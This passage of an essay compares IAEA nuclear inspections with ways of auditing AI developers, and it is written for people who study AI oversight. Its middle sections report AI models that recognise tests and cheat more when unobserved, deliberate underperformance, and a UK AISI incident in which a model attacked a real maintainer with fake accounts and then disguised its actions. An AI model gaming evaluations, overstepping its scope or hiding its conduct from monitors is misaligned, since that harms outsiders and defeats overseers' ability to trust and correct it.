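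Staff know things that no outside measurement will show, such as that a team is using a checkpoint missing from the company's list. An auditor needs to give them a confidential way to report this, because they may be risking their jobs. Cloud providers, chip suppliers and rival developers may also have useful information. Rivals are probably the nearest equivalent to foreign intelligence services, since they are well informed and have their own reasons for talking. Companies would object to anonymous tips from competitors, much as governments objected to foreign intelligence. The IAEA's rules would also suit an auditor, who would check the tip, ask the company for its explanation first, and never treat the tip alone as proof.

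An auditor can use electricity and chip records to calculate an upper limit on what a company could have trained. Suppose a utility tells the auditor that a data centre draws 100 megawatts. If each AI chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, needs 1.4 kilowatts, the site can run about 71,000 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they would take about 40 days to perform 10^26 operations, Belfield's example of a threshold for closer scrutiny.

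This doesn't show that the company trained anything so large, because serving customers uses the same chips and power. But if the company says it has trained no model above the threshold, the auditor knows which site to ask about. Also, if a declared training run needed more computing than all the declared sites could supply, the company must have used another site or given the wrong figures.

Satellite images can help find such a site. At Dair Alzour, analysts learned a lot from the pipes and pumps, and at a data centre they could study the electrical substation and cooling equipment. Krawec suggests research into ordinary, radar and heat-sensing images, which might reveal roughly how much energy a site uses. None of these images would show which model the chips were running, so they are better for finding undeclared buildings than undeclared work in a declared one. A company that rents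 space in someone else's data centre might not need a building of its own.

### A public database of open sources

Krawec proposes that researchers build an AI version of the IAEA's Open Source Information System. The agency's software searches the web for nuclear keywords and twice a day adds new material, including news, papers, company announcements, social media posts, photographs and video. It labels each item by country, facility, author and stage of nuclear fuel production, and uses AI to estimate the item's relevance. Analysts then correct the labels and discard what they don't need. Each analyst covers a set of countries, which takes five minutes to an hour a day.

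The AI version would collect model announcements, research papers, patents, corporate disclosures, leaks and records of chip shipments. Users could search by company, model, country or type of hardware. Independent researchers could start it, and it would cost much less than an inspection.

Much of the database's information, though, would come from the developers themselves. Contradictions among their announcements, papers and patents are worth looking for, but a company that wants to hide a model won't write about it. Shipping records, leaks and victims' reports would be more valuable because the company has less control over them. Whoever runs the database should therefore label each item by where its information originated, so that ten articles repeating one press release don't look like ten independent sources. Krawec acknowledges that coverage would be incomplete.

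When IAEA analysts find a contradiction, they can compare it with confidential declarations and inspection results, and then ask the state to explain. A public database allows neither, so a volunteer who finds a contradiction in public documents can only publish it and hope that the company replies.

### A public trace and a company's records

Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July 2026 shows how important it is that someone can ask companies for information. Hugging Face's investigators found the name of an OpenAI server, while OpenAI had its own alerts from late June and early July. Each company had part of the explanation, but nobody was responsible for combining the parts, so OpenAI did not make the connection until 20 July.

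An assessor with both sets of information could have asked OpenAI what was running on a particular server between 11 and 13 July. Staff would have had to check the logs, and the answer might have come a few days sooner. Asking could not have prevented the attack, which was over before Hugging Face announced it, but a proper response to the June alert might have.

To use outside information, an assessor would need permission to receive it from victims, staff and other companies, and to question the developer about it without revealing the source. The assessor would also need to see the developer's internal alerts. An embedded assessor's contract could allow all of this, but a contract limited to selected models and transcripts would exclude a tip like Hugging Face's.

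## Keeping an inspection from being gamed

Iraq's 1990 plan to make a bomb from its safeguarded reactor fuel depended on knowing when inspectors would visit. Knowing the place or the test questions in advance helps a cheat too. Nuclear inspectors therefore make some visits hard to predict, and they protect their equipment and samples against tampering. AI auditors can use most of these methods with a company, but the methods help less with a model, which may recognise a test from its contents even if the auditor has kept the date secret.

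### Unpredictable visits

Under the standard safeguards agreement, inspectors give 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and usually a week's notice elsewhere. They may also make some routine visits without notice, on random dates. At centrifuge enrichment plants, they can ask to see the halls where the machines run, and the operator has to let them in within two hours, which leaves little time to remove extra pipes.

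At some plants that make reactor fuel, the operator files a record of each shipment before knowing whether inspectors will come to check it, and keeps the material on site for an agreed time in case they do. This prevents the operator from falsifying only the records that inspectors won't check.

As Marvin Miller pointed out, an operator could run undeclared uranium through an enrichment plant between monthly inspections. If inspectors always come on the first and each run takes ten days, twelve visits a year have no chance of catching the work. Now suppose the inspectors draw lots each morning, with a 12 in 365 chance of a visit. They still make about twelve visits a year. If the work would be visible on d days, the chance that they arrive on at least one of them is

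1 − (1 − 12/365)^d

If random visits average twelve a year, the chance that at least one falls during a single ten-day run is 28 per cent. If the operator repeats the run every month, the runs cover 120 days a year and the chance rises to 98 per cent. With four random visits a year it would still be 73 per cent, while with twelve visits on known dates it would be zero.

All this depends on the operator getting no warning. If hiding the work takes two days and inspectors give a week's notice, the chance of catching it is zero again. A fixed quota of twelve visits a year would also weaken the method, because an operator who had received all twelve by October would know that no more were coming until January. With these odds, any given 60-day period also has a 13 per cent chance of passing without a visit, which is one reason to keep some scheduled inspections as well.

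### Seals, instruments and samples

Inspectors also have to trust the items they leave at a site and those they take away. For decades, the IAEA's most common seal was a small metal cap closed over a loop of wire. Staff scratched the inside of each cap and photographed the marks before an inspector used it. When the seal came back to Vienna, they compared the marks with the photograph to check whether the operator had replaced the cap.

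Unattended cameras and detectors sit in housings designed to reveal tampering, and many attach a cryptographic signature to their data. If somebody alters or replaces a recording, the signature no longer matches. Inspectors watch the operator take a sample, then seal the container themselves and send it to the agency's laboratory or a partner laboratory. Environmental samples are labeled with a code so that the analysts don't know which country the samples came from.

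An auditor can use the digital fingerprint of a model's weights as a seal, to show that the model under test is the one customers use. But a developer can also change a model's behaviour through its standing instructions, its filters or the software that decides which model answers a request, so the auditor would need fingerprints of those too. An auditor who runs the tests and grades the answers without relying on the developer's staff is the equivalent of the agency's own laboratory.

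### Gaming by the developer

The best-known case of a company submitting an unrepresentative model involved a popularity ranking, not a safety test. On the website LMArena, users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place there, but users had voted on an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version Meta released. Meta had mentioned this in its announcement, though LMArena said Meta should have been clearer. When the released version was added to the ranking, it placed around 32nd.

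A company can also mislead by choosing favourable results, without lying about the model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had tried 27 private versions on the site before the launch. If 27 equally good versions were each tested once, the best would score about two standard deviations above the average by luck alone. An auditor should therefore ask how many versions and tests the company tried, and choose which ones to report before seeing any scores.

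A different kind of substitution could have misled evaluators in 2026. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic announced that in a narrow set of cases it would alter requests for help with frontier AI development, and steer the model's answers, without telling the user. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the card, Anthropic dropped the secrecy within 48 hours of a strong public reaction, and users can now see when a weaker model takes over. Anthropic had disclosed the practice and meant it to hinder competitors, not evaluators. But someone testing the model's skill at AI research through ordinary access might have measured the effect of the interference instead. Goyal and colleagues' simulations suggest that such an evaluator would struggle to notice the interference from the answers alone.

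Test answers can also reach a model without the developer intending it. BrowseComp is a public test of how well models find obscure information on the web, and its answers have leaked into papers, blog posts and code repositories that a model may find while searching. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model went further, working out which test it was taking and decrypting the answers. A high score is then weak evidence of the ability the test was built to measure.

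### How often models recognise a test

Researchers measure evaluation awareness by reading what a model writes, asking it what it thinks is going on, or examining its activations. The rates depend heavily on the method. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports two rates for Anthropic's Mythos 5 in simulated hacking exercises at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The model raised the possibility of an alignment test, which checks whether it would respect its limits, in only 2 per cent of runs. When researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45 per cent of the time. Neither is the true rate, because a model may suspect a test without writing so, and asking about a task's purpose may itself raise the suspicion.

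Asking a model directly is a better way to learn whether it can tell tests from real use than whether it normally tries to. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) makes this distinction and measures only the ability. It cites an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, on which the best of nine frontier models scored 0.83. The score is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test as more likely to be a test than a random piece of real use. On transcripts of agents at work, the best score was 0.95.

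Activations can reveal a model's awareness of being tested when its text doesn't. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, breaks down the company's behavioural tests by turn. Only the activations suggested awareness in 6.5 per cent of turns, while the text stated it in 1.1 per cent. Another 9.4 per cent were unclear. Reading only the text would have missed most of the awareness the researchers found. The model showed unstated awareness that it might be in a test in about 29 per cent of whole transcripts, which contain many turns.

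Anthropic's latest figures use a stricter measure. An investigator with tools for reading activations reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect the model's awareness to a definite choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 for Mythos 5.1 and 32 for Opus 5. cheema criticises the system card for giving little idea of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. This is a serious omission, since an auditor needs that number to decide how far to discount the other results.

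Evaluators have already lost some results because models can tell when they are being tested. In 2025 Anthropic withheld full scores for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail and murder because the model so often recognised them as tests (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give any alignment assessment of a frontier model for the same reason.

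### When researchers raise or suppress awareness

The simplest experiment is to tell the model it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (November 2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, then repeated it with one added line: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it. Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57 to 53 per cent.

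The work took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But other tests had similar results. Fable 5.2 hardly cheated in most of the environments peralice built as traps, but it did cheat on a task from a public benchmark whose grading had unintended flaws. If that pattern holds, artificial traps will make the newest models look more honest than they are.

Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested is harder. Researchers find a pattern of activations associated with being tested and weaken it while the model works. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic reduced how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 2025. *EvalDetectBench* cites work by Anthropic and others in which changing such patterns altered safety-relevant behaviour. This is better evidence that suspicion affects conduct than a correlation between the two. The effect may be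 small in some models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's activations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that awareness has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

A model might also do badly on a test on purpose. This matters when a company uses test scores to decide which safeguards a model needs, because the model could seem to lack a dangerous skill that it has. Brazilek and Ornament (2026), in *Plan B for Alignment*, cite recent results on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as evidence that models do worse when a test seems to be about safety and better when it seems to be about ability. An auditor can look for this by giving the same tasks twice, described once as a safety test and once as an ability test. A gap between the scores would be informative, but equal scores would not rule out a model that underperforms on both.

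### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

In July 2026 AISI found that agents in one of its own tests had been acting against real people. It had asked seven models to find protected data in a simulated network, and ran the exercise 122 times. The agents had open internet access, and the developers' filters against hacking were off, because AISI wanted to measure the models' full abilities. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs. Nine of those runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and the tenth used GPT-5.6 Sol.

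In the worst run, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a public software project, then created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. When somebody challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. The activity began on 25 July, but AISI noticed only on 28 July, when a general security alarm flagged unusual traffic. Nobody had set up monitoring of the test itself. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

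Faulty prompts in some runs led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. This can't be the whole explanation, because Mythos 5 also overstepped in runs where it had the instructions it needed. The runs also weren't fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. Calculating a rate from 122 runs assumes that one run doesn't influence the next.

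Mythos 5 had written that the people it was targeting were "personas" invented for the exercise. Here a model's belief that it was in a test, or at least its statement that it was, accompanied worse behaviour rather than better.

### Replaying the attack

Järviniemi and colleagues tested how much that belief mattered by restarting the task at the point of the attack, with software imitating the internet. Long-running agents work from a summary of what they have done so far. The researchers added up to 16 facts to Mythos 5's summary, all indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

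After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16 additions in place, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often attacked in circumstances where they said it would do harm. This gap between what the models said and what they did depended on how the question was worded. When the question was simply whether the maintainer was real, the gap appeared clearly in only three models.

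When asked that simpler question, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which plenty of human programmers use. Another was that the computer's clock showed 2026, which was correct. Every clearly invalid reason favoured the conclusion that would let the model continue the task. Less capable Anthropic models gave fewer invalid reasons, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them well. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded convenient conclusions, but had no access to the training data.

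They also built 100 new simulated scenarios to see whether other models would attack outsiders during a hacking exercise.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that its tools' results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Under 10% |
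| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Under 10% |

Astra's 32 per cent may overstate what it would do on the real internet, since it nearly always concluded that its surroundings were fake. The zero scores are just as hard to interpret. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles when it stopped, so it might attack if attacking were easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, but the newer Anthropic models also suspected they were in an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5 did.

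AISI therefore can't say whether the newer models are better behaved or better at recognising tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about this. AISI's caution seems right on the published evidence, because its experiment did not vary awareness of being tested separately from the model.

### What an auditor can do

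Held-out tests, which the auditor keeps secret until using them, are the best protection against leaked answers and against a company that trains on the questions. They are expensive because each one loses value once a developer has seen it, and outsiders can't check a secret test for mistakes. They also don't stop a model from recognising that it is being tested. In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, the researcher Cam (2026) suggests that developers remove details of tests and oversight from the text that models learn from. Only the developer can remove this text, and Cam says the case for doing so still relies heavily on intuition.

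A more realistic setting gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested, but building one takes skilled work, and realism can be dangerous. AISI left the internet open partly to match what a human attacker could do. It now requires a positive reason for internet access, and is adding finer network controls and live monitoring. Telling a model that it is in a simulation doesn't protect real systems. Anthropic reported in September that in four earlier incidents, its testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration error had connected it. An auditor should contain every test as if the model might attack something real.

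Brazilek and Ornament propose the reverse, making real use look more like a test, so that a model with bad intentions could never be sure that nobody was checking. They offer this as an idea for discussion, without experiments. The AISI incident is a reason for caution, because a model that doubts whether anything is real may also doubt that the people it harms are.

Observing models in real use avoids the problem of artificial scenarios, although a model may still suspect a test. Järviniemi and colleagues note that OpenAI found signs that a model thought it was in a simulation in 0.76 per cent of internal traffic. Observation also reduces users' privacy, involves an enormous volume of records, and detects any harm only after it has happened. Automated monitors can also miss misconduct when a model justifies it. Anthropic concluded that its own monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's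 conduct in one of the earlier incidents, because the model's reasoning made the conduct sound legitimate.

Reading activations is the only one of these methods that can detect suspicion the model never expresses. It needs deep access, specialists and considerable judgement, and weakening one pattern may disturb others, so a change in behaviour isn't always caused by the weakened pattern itself. An auditor without that access can still run each important test with and without a plain statement that it is a test, which roughly doubles the number of runs. If behaviour improves sharply with the statement, as Fable 5.2's did, the auditor should not rely on the better figure. If behaviour doesn't change, the model may be consistent, or it may have recognised the test both times.

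## Reporting findings and responding to refusal

An auditor who suspects that a model behaved well only because it recognised a test still has to write a report, and many people will read only the report's main conclusion. The IAEA words its conclusions according to what inspectors could check, and it has a procedure for states that break their agreements or keep inspectors out. That procedure has not resolved Iran's case in more than twenty years. AI assessors have no such procedure, and even those with the most access work under terms that let the developer remove evidence from what they publish.

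### Two conclusions about nuclear material

Each year, for most states with a comprehensive agreement, the IAEA concludes either that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities or, more broadly, that all nuclear material did. In the 1980s the agency could truthfully have drawn the narrower conclusion about Iraq, because the declared reactor fuel was where it should have been.

For 2024, the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 states, including Morocco for the first time. It could draw only the narrower one for 61 others that had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol. Another 45 states had no protocol in force and so could not qualify for the broader conclusion. In its latest annual statement, for 2025, the agency again drew the broader conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others with both agreements.

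The narrower conclusion isn't an accusation. Some states receive it because their protocol is new, and others because they have left questions unanswered for years, but the wording is the same. An AI auditor who gives a limited conclusion should explain why it is limited.

For states with very little nuclear material, a simplified arrangement suspends many of the usual checks. The original version, which 15 states still use according to NEI Magazine, also suspends the duty to send a first report on all nuclear material. These 15 states are very unlikely to have a bomb programme, but the IAEA still tells readers that it has less evidence about them and that its ability to draw a sound conclusion is "significantly affected".

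### Drafting the same conclusions for an AI audit

An AI auditor could use similar wording. The drafts below are illustrations, with sample sizes from the calculations in earlier sections.

| Conclusion | Draft wording | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | "The auditor tested the three models on the company's list. None deleted a protected file in 300 runs each, so under test conditions the rate for each is probably below 1 in 100. The auditor did not look for other models." | Access to the listed models, and proof that they are the ones in use |
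| Broader | "The auditor also found no sign of a model missing from the list. It drew 299 hours of chip time at random and matched all of them to declared work. Undeclared work that took up 1 per cent of chip time would probably have appeared." | Complete computing and usage records, and at least one record that the company does not control |
| None | "The auditor cannot say whether the list is complete, because the company refused access to its computing records on 4 May." | A contract that lets the auditor publish this sentence |

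A real report should give the figures behind "probably", which means 95 per cent confidence in the first draft and a 95 per cent chance of detection in the second. It should also mention any sign that the models recognised the tests. Each conclusion should expire when the company changes the model or its safeguards, which could happen within weeks.

Few auditors could honestly sign the broader version today, because even an audit at the second of Brundage and colleagues' four levels would not catch an undisclosed training run.

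The narrow version also has a problem, since it needs a definite claim to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity.

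An assessor can avoid part of this problem by writing the claims down first. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research will test four claims at OpenAI: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. The third claim covers everything the models did inside the company, so Apollo can confirm it only if the records of internal use are complete.

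Auditors should also report their view of a conclusion separately from their view of the evidence for it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR agreed with the claim, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. Later evidence, including METR's own tests, had persuaded it. If METR had reported only that it agreed, readers would have missed its criticism of the evidence in Anthropic's report.

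### From a finding to the Security Council

The IAEA divides the response to a violation among different bodies. The Director General passes the inspectors' findings to the Board of Governors, which decides whether the facts amount to non-compliance. If they do, the agency's founding statute requires the Board to report the non-compliance to the UN Security Council and call on the state to remedy it. The Board itself can do little more than cut off technical help, ask for the return of materials and equipment, and recommend that the General Conference suspend the state's membership rights by a two-thirds vote. The Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, unless one of its five permanent members vetoes the decision.

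Under the standard safeguards agreement, the Board can go to the Security Council without proof of a diversion if the agency is unable to verify that nothing has been diverted. Without that rule, a state could avoid a finding by refusing inspectors access. The Board used the rule against North Korea in 1993, less than two months after the agency formally requested a special inspection.

This division gives inspectors some protection, because they can report a fact without choosing the punishment. It also lets governments put off a decision for reasons unrelated to the facts.

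### Iran's delayed referral, 2003 to 2006

By November 2003 Iran had admitted to 18 years of secret centrifuge work, and the Director General had reported many breaches. The Board deplored the breaches but avoided the word "non-compliance", which would have obliged it to report Iran to the Security Council. Britain, France and Germany had just persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment and accept inspections under the Additional Protocol, and they didn't want to lose the deal.

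The Director General's report that month also said there was so far "no evidence" that Iran's undeclared work was related to a weapons programme, although it added that the agency would need time to conclude that Iran's nuclear programme was peaceful. American officials objected strongly. In 2015 the agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to building a bomb until the end of 2003. The earlier statement was probably a fair account of the evidence inspectors had, but they had been looking for only a few months, and readers could easily take it as reassurance.

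In August 2005 Iran resumed converting uranium into the gas that centrifuges use. The Board found Iran in non-compliance that September, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions, but put off reporting the country to the Security Council. It voted to do so in February 2006, more than two and a half years after the Director General had first reported Iran's failures.

The delay gave inspectors time to use the protocol to visit places they could not otherwise have entered. Iran stopped applying the protocol within days of the February vote, so the referral deprived the agency of some of its best access. But the delay also showed Iran and other observers that a state could bargain over the consequences of a breach. The Security Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006, after Iran had begun enriching uranium at Natanz.

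### The finding of June 2025 and the attacks

A 2015 agreement with six world powers limited Iran's enrichment and restored the protocol. The United States left the agreement in 2018. Iran then exceeded the limits step by step, and in February 2021 it again stopped applying the protocol.

Meanwhile, inspectors had found traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared. In November 2024 the Board asked for a full assessment based on all available information, including an account of Iran's cooperation. The IAEA issued the assessment, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)*, on 31 May 2025. It concluded that three sites had belonged to an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Iran had given no technically credible explanation for the material there. It had also cleaned up sites and barred experienced inspectors.

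The Director General, Rafael Grossi, told the Board that without Iran's help the IAEA could not provide assurance that the programme was exclusively peaceful. By then Iran had stockpiled over 400 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent. The stockpile contained about 240 kilograms of uranium-235, or nearly ten significant quantities.

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed its enrichment sites nine days later. Grossi said during the war that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. The Board had found only that Iran broke its agreement, but many people treated this as a finding that Iran was building a weapon.

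Iran suspended cooperation after the attacks. In September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on new inspection procedures. By November, the IAEA had regained access to almost all the undamaged facilities in Tehran, but Iran had still sent no report on the bombed sites or the material in them (IAEA, 2025). UN sanctions had returned in the meantime. The Board then passed another resolution demanding information. The *U.S. Statement* (2025) described the resolution as "technical, apolitical". Iran responded to it by declaring the Cairo agreement void.

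A second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought more strikes on nuclear facilities. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reported on 19 November that inspectors had still not returned to the sites bombed in 2025. In the previous three months they had inspected only the Bushehr power plant. Iran had not said what had happened to its highly enriched uranium. According to a confidential report seen by Reuters, the agency was also "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in 2025 but never let anyone inspect (*IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

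Iran says talks on monitoring cannot proceed while it faces military threats, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Its ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, argued that blaming Iran for the interruption punishes the victim of the attacks, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. Grossi told the Security Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

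Grossi is right about the obligation, because the safeguards agreement has no exception for a state under attack. But Iran's fear that others could use inspection results to choose targets isn't absurd, and no inspectorate can remove it. In November the agency was asking only for "incremental steps", as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported.

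### Why the finding did not settle the matter

The Board could establish that Iran had broken its agreement, but it could not make Iran comply. Enforcement depended on governments, which disagreed about what Iran intended and what they were prepared to do about it. Each response also put inspectors' access at risk. Iran cut back inspections after the 2006 referral and again after the 2025 attacks, so governments knew less about its programme when they most needed to know.

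Before the attacks, inspectors used seals, cameras and repeat visits to keep track of the enriched uranium they had measured in Iran. The agency calls this continuity of knowledge. Once it is lost, an old measurement is no longer good evidence of where the material is, and inspectors have to find and measure everything again. The agency aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month, but by November 2026 it had been unable to check nearly ten such quantities for about 17 months.

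The accurate statement is that the agency cannot verify where the material is. If it had then reported no evidence of diversion, the report would have been true but almost worthless, because nobody had been able to look. Reporting a diversion would have meant guessing in a dispute that had already led to two wars. An AI auditor who loses access to a company's logs for three months should likewise report the gap, and should not extend an earlier clean result to cover it.

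### Who can change an AI assessor's report

No AI developer answers to a body like the IAEA's Board. An assessor's main power is to publish its findings, so it matters a good deal who can edit the report.

| Assessment | What the developer can do | What the assessor can tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR's study of four developers, early 2026 | Redact or anonymise any of its non-public information, or leave without explanation before approving its release | Redactions that METR considers highly relevant to its conclusions |
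| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions |

Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic's other evaluators have more limited rights to publish. OpenAI can ask its assessors to delay publication, according to its announcement of the programme.

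The right to redact can have much of the effect of a veto. METR could state its main conclusions freely in its October assessment, but it had to leave out most of its best evidence. Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

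Anthropic's reason is serious, since a report meant to reduce risk shouldn't speed up a race between developers. It is also commercially convenient, and readers can't tell how much each motive mattered. As Cotra argues, nobody can develop safety standards if they have to rely on judgements they can't examine.

Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing anything it learned from talking to OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was off for two weeks in June, Apollo would need to find this in the logs or get OpenAI to confirm it. The rule stops a faulty memory from becoming a published finding, but people often know things that were never logged. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can at least disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

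The IAEA's reports on Iran are confidential when they first go to governments, but Iran doesn't get to edit them. An AI audit could copy this by sending the unredacted report to a few outside readers, such as a government institute and a second assessor, who would say publicly whether the redactions changed the overall impression. The developer would have to trust a few more people with its secrets, but the public would no longer depend on one assessor's word.

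### Who pays, and who needs whom

The IAEA's member states share the cost of inspections, so a state can't end its own inspection by refusing to pay. Among the embedded assessors, METR comes closest to this arrangement because most of its funding comes from donations. It has taken no money from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free access to their models. It cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers. It also earns a little from advising the European AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

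The prospect of being bought by a developer can also compromise an assessor. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. That is to Goodfire's credit, but an assessor that a developer might one day buy has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess, which is a sensible minimum.

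METR's need for good relations with developers also shaped its study of four of them, and was one reason it gave for letting the companies leave the study silently. METR also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. The companies could not approve or block the final report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements, and METR stood by its conclusions.

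Leaving out a claim you can't defend is ordinary good practice. Letting companies withdraw silently was the worst of these concessions, because those with the most to hide would have had the most reason to do it. All four companies stayed, but readers would never have known if a fifth had left.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors also depend on staff who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

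The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

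Both accounts could be partly true. A company can have a legitimate rule about sensitive information, and researchers can break it while doing what they believe their job requires. The public evidence doesn't show which account is closer to the truth. Either way, other employees may now hesitate to answer an assessor's questions. Before an assessment begins, the developer should put in writing what staff may tell the assessor and promise not to punish anyone who stays within those limits. An assessor could also ask to interview people without a manager present.

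### What an assessor can do when a developer refuses

No AI assessor can report a developer to a body with the Security Council's powers. When a developer refuses a request, the assessor can first ask for another way to answer the same question, as IAEA inspectors can under the Additional Protocol. The assessor should set a deadline. The IAEA's Board gave North Korea a month, but a few days would be better for logs that a company can delete. If the deadline passes, the assessor has three main options.

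The easiest response is to publish the refusal. This does some harm to the developer's reputation and lets customers, insurers and governments draw their own conclusions. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI already provides for it. But a developer may have a good reason to refuse, such as a customer's privacy, and readers may assume guilt anyway. Describing the refused material in detail can also reveal a secret. Assessors who publish refusals may receive fewer invitations, so contracts should establish the right to publish them from the start.

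An assessor can also withdraw, so that the developer can no longer cite the audit as proof of good behaviour. Withdrawing is right if the missing access makes every possible conclusion misleading. It makes less sense if only one question is affected, because the assessor gives up everything else it could have learned, and the developer may hire someone less demanding. The IAEA, for example, has kept inspecting Bushehr while Iran refuses access elsewhere. An assessor that does withdraw should give its reasons publicly, because leaving silently helps only the developer.

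A regulator may be the only body able to force the developer to answer. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and carry out its own evaluations. California's SB 53 gives the public a way to report critical safety incidents, but a refusal to open some files is not such an incident. An assessor who goes to a regulator may breach a confidentiality agreement, and SB 53's protections for employees who report dangers may not cover an outsider. Companies may also share less with assessors they regard as informants for the government. The contract should therefore name the regulators an assessor may approach and state what the assessor may show them.

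## Turning a missed violation into a lasting rule

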